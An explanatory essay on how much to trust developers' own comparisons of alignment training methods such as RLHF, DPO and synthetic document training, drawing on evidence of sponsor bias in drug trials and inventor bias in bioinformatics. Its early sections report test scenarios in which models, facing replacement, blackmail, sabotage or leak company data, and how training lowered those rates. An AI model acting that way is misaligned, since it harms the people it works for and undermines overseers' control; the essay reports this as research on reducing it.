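# How much to trust developers' own comparisons of alignment training methods

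## What a developer's comparison of alignment training methods consists of

An alignment training method is a procedure that turns a pretrained language model, which has only learned to predict text, into one that behaves as its makers intend, for example honestly or without causing harm. There are many such methods, and most of the evidence that a method works better than another comes from its developer, the team that devised it. The developer is often an AI company that sells models trained with that method.

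AI companies act on these comparisons. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic, which sells the Claude models, on how to stop a model from blackmailing or sabotaging people in pursuit of its goals. In one experiment, training on conversations in which the model passes up the harmful option cut the rate of such behaviour from 22% to 15%. Training on conversations in which it also reasons about its values cut the rate to about 3%. Findings of this sort became the basis of most changes to Claude's safety training data between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also spread between companies. In Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, researchers adapt a related method from Anthropic to Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model.

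Outsiders have little evidence beyond what developers publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that most third-party assessments rely on public information, which rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test or whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment published in February, notes that developers differ widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards.

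### The training methods

Pretraining teaches a model to continue a web page, which is a different skill from following an instruction helpfully and safely. The most direct way to teach the second skill is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write good answers to a set of prompts and the developer trains the model to reproduce them.

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an excellent one, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The team hired 40 contractors and began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which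 answer the contractors would prefer. In the last step, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

That algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO). Its main feature, introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), is a clip on each update. Once the probability of an action has moved a set fraction from its old value, moving it further doesn't improve the objective, which removes the incentive for large changes to the model in one step. RLHF usually adds a penalty for drifting from the SFT model, because the reward model's scores are reliable only for answers that resemble its training data.

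Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the goal of RLHF, which is high reward with a penalty for drift. For any given reward, mathematicians can write down the model that best meets this goal. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round, so that it gives the reward in terms of the model. One term in it is too expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt and cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. What remains is a loss, a quantity for training to make small, that needs nothing except pairs of better and worse answers:

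$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big], \qquad \text{where } s(y) = \log\dfrac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

- $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ the answer that people preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected. $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of such triples, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$.
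- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability for the reference model, a frozen copy that is normally the SFT model.
- $s(y)$ compares the two: it is above 0 if training has made answer $y$ more likely than it was under the reference model, and below 0 if less likely.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that the developer fixes before training.

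The setting $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the reference to fit the preferences. At the start of training the two models are identical, $s$ is 0 for both answers, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse, the loss falls only to 0.63 with $\beta = 0.1$, so there is still much to gain from moving further. With $\beta = 0.5$ the same change lowers the loss to 0.41, leaving less to gain from moving further. A higher $\beta$ therefore keeps the model closer to the reference. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, found that DPO's results depend strongly on $\beta$ and on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update.

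In synthetic document training, a language model writes many articles, essays or stories about how an AI model behaves and why. The developer then trains on them as if they were ordinary pretraining text, usually before SFT.

### The choices inside a comparison

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, compared a method of this last kind with existing ones. The new method uses documents that discuss a "model spec", a written statement of how the model should behave, followed by SFT on example conversations. The test casts the model as a company's email agent that discovers it may be replaced and could prevent this by doing harm, for instance by leaking company data. The new method reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5%, compared with 48% for the existing method used as a baseline.

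Those figures are for one starting model, Qwen2.5-32B. On a second, Qwen3-32B, the new method cut the rate from 54% to 7% and the baseline cut it to 14%, so the new method's advantage was 7 percentage points, compared with 43 on Qwen2.5-32B. Changing the starting model can also reverse a ranking. Xiaoyi Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared five methods on the same school mathematics test at two model sizes. SimPO, a variant of DPO, ranked last at 1.5 billion parameters and first at 7 billion. Developers usually report results for their methods on different models, data and tests, so comparing the published scores reveals little about which method is better.

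The result of a comparison can depend on the amount of training data as well as the kind. Li and colleagues varied the number of example conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. With 80,000 conversations on Qwen3-32B, the stronger baseline caught up with the new method, and both came close to zero harmful actions. The team deserves credit for publishing this, because a paper that stopped at a smaller number would have left a different impression even though all its figures were correct.

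The stronger baseline in *Model Spec Midtraining* is SFT on conversations with written-out reasoning. Li and colleagues based it on the SFT stage of deliberative alignment, a method from OpenAI, so the result doesn't evaluate that whole method. Ouyang and colleagues had shown earlier how much the choice of baseline can affect a result. Their contractors preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but preferred the same InstructGPT model only 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a prompt with a few examples to help it follow instructions.

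The tuning budget, the number of settings a method may try before its developer reports a result, is harder for outsiders to see. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues treated DPO and PPO equally by trying four values for each of the setting that holds the model near its reference. For their experiment on summarizing forum posts, they write that they did not meaningfully tune $\beta$, DPO's version of that setting. Yet their appendix gives $\beta$ as 0.5 for that task, against a default of 0.1. There may be an innocent reason, such as a value carried over from earlier work, but readers can't tell from the paper how many values the team tried.

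A developer also picks the metric. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 as an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers, and tried two wordings of its instructions. DPO's summaries beat PPO's in 47% of pairs under the simpler wording and in 54% when the instructions also asked for concision, so the winner according to the judge depended on the wording. The team had a decent argument for using the second wording for its main results, because the simpler one favoured long, repetitive summaries and human raters preferred DPO in 58% of pairs.

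The developer's last two choices are how many times to run the training and which results to publish. Training involves random choices, fixed by a number called the seed, and a new seed gives a somewhat different model. Li and colleagues trained with four seeds for their main results and with one for the test of data quantity. Readers can't tell from the paper whether the developer left any results out.

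Competent teams can make these choices differently and reach opposite conclusions. Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO's summaries beat human-written ones in about 61% of cases, compared with 57% for PPO at its best. A year later Xu, Fu and colleagues, who had invented neither method, identified what PPO needs to perform well and found that it then beat the alternatives in every test they ran (*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, 2024).

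### What a reported difference is made of

A simple sum helps to keep these influences apart. It is a device of this text and comes from none of the works cited:

**reported difference = true difference + tuning advantage + effect of choosing the metric + effect of chance and selection**

The true difference is the gap that would remain if the developer tuned both methods equally well, averaged over many seeds and measured the outcome that people care about. It is specific to a starting model, set of training data and baseline, so these have no terms of their own. The tuning advantage is what the new method gains because its developer searched harder for good settings for it than for the baseline. The effect of choosing the metric is the amount by which the chosen measurement overstates the new method's performance relative to the baseline. The last term covers luck in the seeds and test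 questions, and the developer's choice of which runs to show. Luck alone would favour the baseline as often as the new method, but choosing among results after seeing them tends to favour the method people hope will win.

Take an invented case. A developer reports that models trained with a new method misbehave in 18% of test cases and models trained with the baseline in 30%, a difference of 12 points. The team tried twenty settings for the new method and one for the baseline; an equal search would have brought the baseline down to 27%, so 3 points are tuning advantage. The headline test favours the new method by 3 points more than real use would. The published run was the luckiest of five seeds, and 2 points better than their average. That leaves a true difference of 4:

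12 = 4 + 3 + 3 + 2

The new method is still better, by a third of the published margin. But a reader sees only the published 12, which could also come from a true difference of 14 and a tuning advantage of −2, if the team had spent its effort on the baseline. Rafailov and colleagues suggest an error in this direction when they say their results may underestimate DPO. The sum is also a simplification, since the terms can overlap. For example, a team that tunes its method on the test it later reports gains from both tuning and the metric.

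### Inventors and sellers

Two separate interests can influence developers' comparisons of alignment training methods. The inventor of a method wants it to win, whether for reputation, further funding or the satisfaction of having been right. A company selling a model wants it to look safe and capable, regardless of who invented the method used to train it.

Anthropic both devises training methods and sells models trained with them. Rafailov and colleagues, who worked mainly at Stanford University, were trying to establish a method but had no model to sell. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) marks references from AI companies with an asterisk, including the one it gives for RLHF. This is a useful warning about sellers, but a university team's very favorable report on its own method would not get an asterisk.

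A developer can also publish a negative result about someone else's method. OpenAI did so in March 2026 with *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, which tested a form of synthetic document training that another group had devised. The researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI systems, a second on the same number about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. After further training in reasoning, the three models did not differ significantly on average in tests where they acted as agents. We can infer little from this about how OpenAI would treat a disappointing result for a method of its own, or for one that its products already relied on.

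Xiaoyi Li devised none of the methods in the comparison described above, so Li has no inventor's interest in any of them. Li is not entirely disinterested, however, because the study also introduces Li's own benchmark.

People disagree about which of these interests matters, and how much. Some argue that a seller's comparison should be trusted much less, because drug trials have a record of sponsor bias, the tendency of studies to favour the product of whoever paid for them. Others expect anyone who tests their own method to favour it, whether or not they have a product to sell. A third group argues that developers' comparisons deserve substantial weight, because developers know their methods and models better than outsiders do and suffer the consequences if they choose wrongly.

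## The view that a seller's comparison needs a large discount

The best evidence on how a seller's interest affects a comparison comes from medicine. Drug companies pay for many trials of their own products, governments and charities pay for others, and most published reports name the funder. Since the mid-1990s researchers have compared the outcomes of trials with different funders. People who want to heavily discount AI companies' comparisons argue that a company testing its own training method is in much the same position as a drug company testing its own drug.

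### The record in drug trials

In 2017 Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues brought this research together in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. The review included 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies funded in other ways. The sponsored studies had favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 1.17 to 1.37. At that ratio, if 60 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

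Sponsored studies also had favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. The conclusions researchers wrote in these studies agreed less often with the results they had measured, with a ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98).

Reviewers of medical evidence rate trials on a standard list of weaknesses, such as whether doctors could foresee which treatment the next patient would get. The Cochrane team found no difference between sponsored and other studies on most of these. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. An earlier review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (2003), reported that none of the 13 studies that examined methods found company-funded research to be of poorer quality. A trial can evidently pass the standard checks and still be biased towards its sponsor. Lisa Bero, the senior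 author of the 2017 Cochrane review, spoke of "definitive evidence" of bias in Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). Her team graded the evidence more cautiously, as moderate quality for efficacy results and low quality for conclusions.

Many of those trials compared a drug with a placebo. A comparison of two training methods is more like a trial of two competing drugs, and the record of those trials looks worse. In *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues (2007) examined 192 randomized trials that compared a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, with another statin or a different type of drug. They treated the newer statin as the "test drug", or the only statin if the other drug was a different type. Among the 95 trials that declared industry funding, the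 odds of results favouring the test drug were 20.16 times as high when its own maker had paid. For conclusions favouring the test drug, the odds ratio was 34.55. Both figures are adjusted for other features of the trials, such as blinding.

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an odds ratio of 20 does not mean "twenty times as often". Suppose the test drug wins 20% of the trials its maker did not fund, which is odds of 0.25. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 20.16 gives odds of about 5, or a win in 83% of trials. The confidence interval for that odds ratio runs from 4.37 to 92.98, which in this example corresponds to win rates from 52% to 96%. The interval for conclusions is wider, from 7.09 to 168.4. We can be confident that funding by the maker was associated with better results for its drug, but not about how strong the association was.

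Across all 192 trials, Bero and colleagues found no significant difference between industry-funded trials and the rest. The results depended instead on which company had paid. This makes sense because if two rivals each bias trials in their own favor, the biases roughly cancel out when the trials are pooled.

The same pattern produced the title of Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006), *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*. All three are antipsychotics, drugs used mainly for schizophrenia. The researchers took the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials that compared two such drugs and replaced the drug names with "DRUG A" and "DRUG B". Two physicians who didn't know the sponsors then judged which drug each abstract favoured, and in 27 of the 30 they chose the sponsor's. For several pairs of drugs, the winner changed when the other company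 paid. The scoring was rather generous, because it counted a win for the sponsor even when the drugs were described as about equal and the sponsor's had only a minor advantage, but minor advantages ought to favour each side about equally often.

The pattern has outlasted reforms introduced around 2005. In *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies*, Gazendam, Slawaska-Eng and colleagues (2022) examined 157 trials of biologics (drugs derived from living organisms, such as antibodies and vaccines) published in three leading medical journals from 2018 to 2020. Among trials whose main outcome the team could classify, 85% of industry-funded trials were positive, compared with 67% of the others.

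### How a sponsor's drug comes to win

*Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (Sismondo, 2021) describes how drug companies and their contractors design most sponsored trials, run them, analyse the data and draft the articles, even when university researchers appear as the authors. An AI company generally does all this under its own name. In both cases, the seller makes nearly every choice between the question and the published answer, and can favour its own product without falsifying anything.

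A sponsor can make its drug look better by testing it against a weak comparator, such as a placebo. Gazendam and colleagues' counts show that 68% of industry-funded trials used a placebo or no comparator, against 49% of other trials. (Their text gives 78% for the industry-funded trials, apparently by mistake.) When the comparator is another drug, the sponsor can still choose its dose. Studies in the mid-1990s found that risperidone works best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses cause more side effects without more benefit. Its manufacturer tested it at 2 to 6 mg in some trials, while Heres and colleagues found that competitors consistently used higher doses, and some trials allowed 12 mg. Other trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg a day, below its most effective dose of 20 mg.

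In an alignment comparison, the untreated model corresponds to the placebo. InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3 was smaller when GPT-3 had a helpful prompt, which shows how much a stronger baseline can matter. Hyperparameters, the training settings that people choose in advance, correspond to the dose. If a baseline is trained with the wrong learning rate or a poor value of DPO's $\beta$, the report names the method correctly, but readers never see how well it can work. Heres and colleagues suggested that drug sponsors ask the rival manufacturer to recommend a dose, and a developer could likewise ask the baseline's inventors how to set it up.

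Of the 192 statin trials, 189 measured only surrogate outcomes, mostly ones like cholesterol levels that stand in for the heart attacks and deaths that patients care about. Surrogates are quicker to measure but sometimes mislead. Gazendam and colleagues cite a company-funded trial in which the diabetes drug rosiglitazone had a highly significant effect on blood sugar but no significant clinical benefit over other single drugs. Because nearly every statin trial used surrogates, they can't by themselves explain why the winner varied with the funder. But in *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials*, Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado (2017) found that in drug trials the gap between company-funded and nonprofit-funded research appeared with surrogate outcomes and not with clinical ones.

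Almost every outcome measured in alignment research is a surrogate. A staged test in which a model can blackmail an executive stands in for what the model would do in real use, and an LLM judge's preference stands in for a person's. Developers have good reason to use surrogates, since serious misbehaviour is rare and nobody wants to wait for it to happen, but this lets them choose among many plausible tests.

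A sponsor can also choose the standard for success. In a non-inferiority trial, it aims to show only that its drug is not much worse than the old one. Heres and colleagues criticised trials that would declare two drugs equivalent if the new one kept just over 60% of the older drug's effect. *Unique aspects of clinical trials of invasive therapies for chronic pain* (Cohen, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) cites an analysis of head-to-head trials from 2011, in which 55 of 57 trials designed to show non-inferiority or equivalence had favourable results. A developer makes a similar claim when it reports that a new method improves safety while leaving the model "about as helpful" as before. The developer decides how large a loss still counts as "about as helpful", unless someone sets the limit in advance.

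**Selective publication.** In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) identified 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, but found results for only 23% of them in a very thorough collection of trial data. Better results made publication considerably more likely for drugs with a financial backer in the trial, but the link was weak for other drugs. Companies can also publish a success more than once. Heres and colleagues describe conference posters that presented a single trial under different first authors, which made it look like several independent studies.

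An AI company can hide a disappointing comparison more easily than a drug company can hide a trial. Training a small model may take hours, and it involves no patients, hospitals or ethics committees who would know about the experiment. Outsiders could count the missing trials in Oostrom's study because a public register listed them, but there is no such register for alignment experiments.

Heres and colleagues found that reports often gave details of results that favoured the sponsor, but mentioned other results only in a brief sentence near the end or not at all. Ornelas, Pazini and colleagues read the conclusions of 82 company-sponsored trials from 2021 and 2022 for *Conclusions of clinical trials assessing monoclonal antibodies and sponsored by pharmaceutical industry* (2024). Only 13% of the conclusions mentioned uncertainty in the estimates. The need for further studies appeared in 26%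 of conclusions where the sponsor controlled the data and publication, compared with 68% where it didn't. Most other differences between these groups were not statistically significant, and the study included no independently funded trials for comparison.

The alignment counterpart is the abstract or blog post, which is all most people read. A summary of model spec midtraining that gave its 43-point lead on one starting model but not its 7-point lead on the other would be accurate, but it would lead readers to overestimate the method.

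### Whether companies simply back better drugs

A sponsor's drug could also come out ahead more often for an innocent reason. Trials are expensive, and a sensible company will pay for them only when it expects its drug to do well. Cohen and colleagues add that companies can afford trials large enough to detect a real effect, and may select patients more strictly and use more realistic outcome measures. Independent funders could be neutral and still find fewer successes if they test less promising drugs. So even if Sismondo is right that independent funding has no consistent slant, that doesn't support Sismondo's conclusion that the gap must be due to industry bias.

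The contradictory antipsychotic trials are harder to explain this way. Good judgement about which drug to back can't explain why olanzapine did better than risperidone in one company's trials and worse in the other's. Differences in dose or in the choice of patients could, but the sponsor makes those choices.

Oostrom tested the innocent explanation more directly by comparing trials of the same pair of drugs under different funders. Wyeth sold the antidepressant Effexor, which was more effective than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Oostrom then extended the comparison to 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, and found that companies do test more effective drugs and also compare them with weaker treatments. But even when the pair of drugs was the same, a drug did better if its maker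 was involved. The gain was 0.17 standard deviations, about half the 0.35 by which drugs, on average, beat the placebo or the least effective treatment in the same trial.

The gain rose to 83% of the average advantage when Oostrom looked only at industry-funded trials, where the rival drug's maker may be paying for the other trials. It was 39% for drug pairs that also had trials without any sponsor. The overall result came mainly from the antidepressant trials. For antipsychotics alone, the estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero, which somewhat weakens any case that rests on Heres and colleagues.

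Oostrom's work also casts doubt on how much dosing explains. For a given pair of drugs, sponsored and other trials used similar doses, and measurable features of trial design accounted for only about 4% of the sponsor's gain. Selective publication accounted for between 50% and 90%, depending on assumptions about how many trials remain hidden. Design could still matter, because the interval around the 4% estimate runs from −38% to 45%, and Oostrom could not measure everything a sponsor controls, such as how closely doctors monitored patients. Heres and colleagues called their own account of the causes speculative.

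Alignment comparisons leave more room than drug trials to handicap a baseline, even by accident. A drug's reasonable doses are public knowledge and span a narrow range, whereas a training method can have several interacting settings, and a new starting model may need different values for them. The evidence from drug trials therefore doesn't show that tuning matters little in alignment comparisons.

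### Winning more often and winning by more

A risk ratio of 1.27 describes how often the sponsor's drug comes out ahead, which even a small exaggeration of its benefits can change a great deal. It does not mean that sponsors exaggerate those benefits by 27%.

Statins are fairly similar drugs, and when drugs are similar, a slight bias can produce a large odds ratio. Suppose two drugs are equally good, and chance moves the measured difference between them by about one point in a typical trial (a standard deviation of 1). Unbiased trials would put the sponsor's drug ahead half the time. A bias of 1.3 points in its favor would put it ahead about 90% of the time, an odds ratio of roughly 9. If the sponsor's drug were truly better by 10 points, a bias of 5 points would inflate its reported advantage by half but barely show in the odds ratio, because the drug would have won anyway.

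Sponsored studies can reach favourable conclusions more often without reporting larger effects. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports that 18 of 19 industry-sponsored animal experiments had favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of 28 others, but the independent experiments gave larger estimates of the drugs' benefit.

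A reader deciding how far to discount a published margin needs evidence about size, and there is much less of it. The Cochrane team found 19 papers on sponsorship and effect size, but the papers reported their data too differently to combine, and their results varied. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado calculated effect sizes for 509 trials in three major journals. In company-funded trials, the odds of a good outcome were 1.92 times as high on the new treatment as in the control group, compared with 1.32 times in nonprofit-funded trials. However, the trials covered different treatments for different diseases, so part of the gap may reflect real differences between the treatments. Oostrom's estimate is the most useful because it avoids this problem. It suggests that "a large discount" is a fair description for antidepressants, at least in published trials. But it covers only one area of medicine,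 and the effect shrank after journals began to require trial registration in 2005.

### What carries over to AI companies

Judging by the drug record, when a company reports that its own method won, the margin is more likely to be too large than too small. A careful methods section does not rule this out, since sponsored trials did as well as others on the standard checks. A comparison by a rival, or by someone with no product at stake, is therefore stronger evidence than another favourable report from the same company. If two companies each find that their own method beats the other's, readers should suspect the comparisons before looking for a technical explanation.

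Discounting a seller's comparison doesn't justify treating independent work as automatically better. Heres and colleagues praised the high technical standards of many industry trials, and noted that the independent trials in their sample had as few as nine patients per group. A university team with no stake in the result can still reach a wrong conclusion from a small comparison.

The figures of 1.27, 20 and 49% from medicine also can't be applied to a paper about language models. They come from large sets of trials in which different funders tested the same kinds of product, sometimes the same pair of products. Alignment research has no comparable set. The evidence can be thin even for other industries that fund research on their own products. *Association of Industry Sponsorship With Outcomes of Nutrition Studies* screened 775 reports on food research and found 12 that met its criteria.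 Only two of those examined whether sponsorship was associated with statistically significant results, and their data could not be combined.

Drug trials are also more tightly regulated than comparisons of training methods. In the United States, a drug company must submit its trial reports to the Food and Drug Administration, which recommends three to five controlled trials for a new antidepressant and advises testing it against the current standard treatment as well as a placebo. Drug companies also face rules on registering trials and a reporting checklist called CONSORT. AI companies have no equivalent regulator when they compare training methods, though proposals for outside auditing are meant to narrow that gap. With fewer checks, their bias could be worse than any documented in drug trials. But no approval worth billions of dollars depends on a single comparison of training methods,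 so AI companies lack one of the strongest motives to bias the result.

AI companies also have a different kind of commercial motive. Wyeth could not switch to selling Prozac if its own drug lost, but an AI company whose new method loses to a published baseline can usually train its next model with the baseline. When Anthropic compared two kinds of training conversation, it could have adopted either, so it had little commercial reason to prefer one. It had a much stronger interest in showing that the chosen training made Claude safe. The drug analogy is closest when a company's comparison supports a claim about its product, and weaker when the company is choosing between training methods for its own use. Oostrom found larger sponsor effects for drugs with bigger markets, which fits the idea that the discount should grow with the money at stake.

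A fixed discount would work poorly even if someone could estimate the right size on average. Halving the 12-point margin in the previous section's invented example gives 6, which is closer to the true difference of 4. But if the developer had worked harder on the baseline and the true difference were 14, halving the margin would increase the error from 2 points to 8. A reader has to know how the developer ran the comparison to tell these cases apart.

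The drug record also doesn't show why the sponsor's product wins. The company that sells a drug has often developed it as well, and its staff may have spent a decade on it. Studies that compare the maker's trials with everyone else's are therefore comparing people who have both a product to sell and an idea to defend with people who mostly have neither. If pride in the idea explains much of the sponsor's advantage, a university team that invents a training method and sells nothing would need almost as large a discount as an AI company.

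## The view that any inventor of a method is biased, commercial or not

Some statisticians and computational biologists think readers should discount a university team's comparisons much as they would a company's. Researchers in these fields often publish new methods for analysing data, and usually test each one against older methods in the same paper. *The self‐assessment trap* (Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky, 2011) surveyed 57 papers whose authors had assessed their own methods, and found none in which they rated their method as good but not the best. Journals and referees often demand a comparison with older methods, so authors end up having to judge their own work.

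*The self-assessment trap* (2011), a statistician's post on the blog Simply Statistics, describes a genomics conference where every speaker's results table ranked the speaker's own method first and a program called Bowtie second. The statistician concluded that Bowtie was the best. The speakers had a reason to favour their own methods but not Bowtie.

The statistician Anne-Laure Boulesteix, at the University of Munich, has done much of the research measuring this bias. In *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013) read 55 papers that compared ways of training a program to sort cases into known categories. None of the 43 papers that introduced a new method concluded that it was worse than existing ones, though about a third claimed only that it did about as well. Of the 12 papers that compared existing methods without introducing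 one, five named no clear winner.

A more recent survey, *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026), found an even more lopsided record in research on SMOTE, a technique that creates artificial examples of a rare category so that a program can learn to recognise it. Of 69 studies that proposed a method, 68 reported it as the best overall. A method that led in one study came below the new proposal in every later study that included it. The survey also describes a test of 85 such methods by a researcher with no stake in the ranking. Despite 25 years of almost unbroken reported progress, the best method beat the original SMOTE by only 0.003 to 0.009, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

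*Putting benchmarks in their rightful place* (Peters, Brenner et al., 2018) points out that not all of these claims to beat every rival can be correct. But a high win rate doesn't prove bias by itself, because researchers drop many ideas that fail, and new methods ought to be better than old ones on average. To measure the bias, someone has to check how the same methods perform when other people compare them.

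### Following the same pair of methods

Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, looked for neutral comparisons of software that cleans up raw data from one type of microarray, a chip that measures chemical marks on DNA. Suppose method A exists, and a team publishes method B with a test in which B beats A. Later, another team publishes method C and compares it with both. This team wants C to win but has no obvious reason to care whether A or B does better, so Buchka and colleagues counted its comparison of A and B as neutral. They also counted later papers that compared A and B without introducing a method.

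They found 27 relevant papers. These contained 19 pairs of methods that both the newer method's inventors and at least one neutral team had compared. They then repeated the analysis counting each test within a paper separately, which raised the number of pairs to 28. A tie counted as half a win.

| How often the newer method won | Inventors' papers | Neutral papers |
|---|---|---|
| Counting whole papers | 94.7% (18 of 19) | 64.3% (49.5 of 77) |
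| Counting separate tests | 83.2% (136.5 of 164) | 61.2% (408.5 of 667) |

If newer methods were no better than older ones, neutral teams would favour them about 50% of the time. They favoured them 64.3% of the time, which suggests some real progress, and the gap between that and the inventors' 94.7% suggests that inventors overstate it. General progress can't explain the gap, because both figures come from the same pairs. The 83.2% figure shows that inventors report losing some individual tests. A method that wins most of its tests will usually win overall, so the rise from 83.2% to 94.7% is not in itself a sign of bias.

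Buchka and colleagues call their study illustrative. They did not search the literature systematically or assess the papers' quality. The person who extracted the results knew which papers came from inventors, expected those papers to be too optimistic, and sometimes had to interpret ambiguous graphs. Some methods changed between papers as their developers released new versions. The team could not calculate confidence intervals because comparisons within a paper are not independent. They also recorded only which method performed better, not by how much.

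Carelessness in the neutral comparisons and selective publication could also widen the gap, without any inventor running an unfair test. Eight years earlier, Boulesteix and colleagues had warned that researchers who introduce a new method give less attention to the older ones, so their rankings of the older methods may be unreliable. Random errors in those rankings would pull the neutral figure towards 50%. To illustrate selective publication, Boulesteix and colleagues imagine ten teams with the same unhelpful idea. Eight get disappointing results and publish nothing, one gets lucky, and one adjusts the method until it wins. Readers then see two successes and no failures, even though the lucky team did nothing wrong.

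### What an inventor's win is worth

These figures allow a rough estimate of how often a neutral team would confirm an inventor's win. Imagine 1,000 comparisons that follow the whole-paper rates. Inventors claim a win in 947 of them, and neutral teams favour the newer method in 643. Even if all 643 are among the 947, neutral teams confirm only 68% of the claimed wins:

$$P(\text{neutral win}\mid\text{claimed win}) \;\le\; \frac{P(\text{neutral win})}{P(\text{claimed win})} = \frac{0.643}{0.947} \approx 0.68$$

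The lowest possible figure is not much lower, at 62%. Inventors claimed a win in 947 of the 1,000 comparisons. If neutral teams favoured the newer method in all of the other 53, they confirmed 590 of the claimed wins.

A reader who knew only that one method was newer would expect it to win a neutral test 64% of the time. Learning that its inventors had reported a win would raise that estimate to at most 68%. Nearly all inventors report a win, so the report barely helps distinguish good methods from bad ones. Intharah and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the 68 winning methods in their survey.

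The calculation depends on both rates describing the same pairs, weighted equally. The 19 pairs supplied 77 neutral comparisons, however, so pairs that other teams tested many times count for more. If those pairs included the weaker new methods, the true figure would be above 68%. But later authors may have ignored many poor methods, which would lower the true figure for all new methods. The calculation also uses the neutral result as the standard, although neutral teams make mistakes too. With the rates for separate tests, the upper limit is 74%.

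All this evidence comes from one branch of bioinformatics, where methods cost little to run and many teams can repeat a comparison. Alignment training costs more and may be more sensitive to its settings, so the rate of confirmation could be quite different. The 0.68 figure also doesn't measure the size of an advantage, so multiplying a published margin by it would be a mistake.

In the dispute over DPO and PPO, a neutral team also contradicted DPO's inventors, most of whom were at a university. One case can't show how often this happens, but it shows that alignment researchers with no product to sell can also claim a win that others dispute.

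### How inventors come out ahead

Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, investigated why methods do worse after their first paper. For each of two tasks, they took two papers that each introduced a method and reproduced their results. They then tested each method using the data sets, competing methods and measures of success from the other paper on the same task. Three of the four methods did worse under the other paper's design.

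PINSPlus, for example, sorts cancer patients into groups that may have different forms of a disease. Under its inventors' design, it found groups with significantly different survival in 25 of 34 data sets and clearly beat its three competitors. Under the other design, it was among the three worst methods on a nearly identical measure. All ten cancer types in the other design were also in the inventors' design, where PINSPlus had succeeded on nine of them. Neither team's choices looked unreasonable, but the teams prepared data from the same public source differently, and Nießl and colleagues think this explains most of the change.

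The other two methods that did worse, SFMEB and MBCdeg, are used to find genes whose activity differs between groups of samples. SFMEB came first in 13 of the 15 simulated settings that its inventors designed, but last in 17 of the 24 settings in the other design. MBCdeg came last in 10 of the 15 settings that SFMEB's inventors designed.

The exception was NEMO, the other cancer method, which still beat its competitors under the design used for PINSPlus. NEMO's inventors had tested it with a design from a benchmark they had published earlier, so they had less opportunity to shape the test around the method. Of Intharah and colleagues' 69 studies, only one didn't report its own method as the best, and it was also the only one with a plan registered in advance. Both cases fit the idea that fixing the test early limits the inventor's advantage, but they are only two cases, and Nießl and colleagues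 warn against generalizing from four methods.

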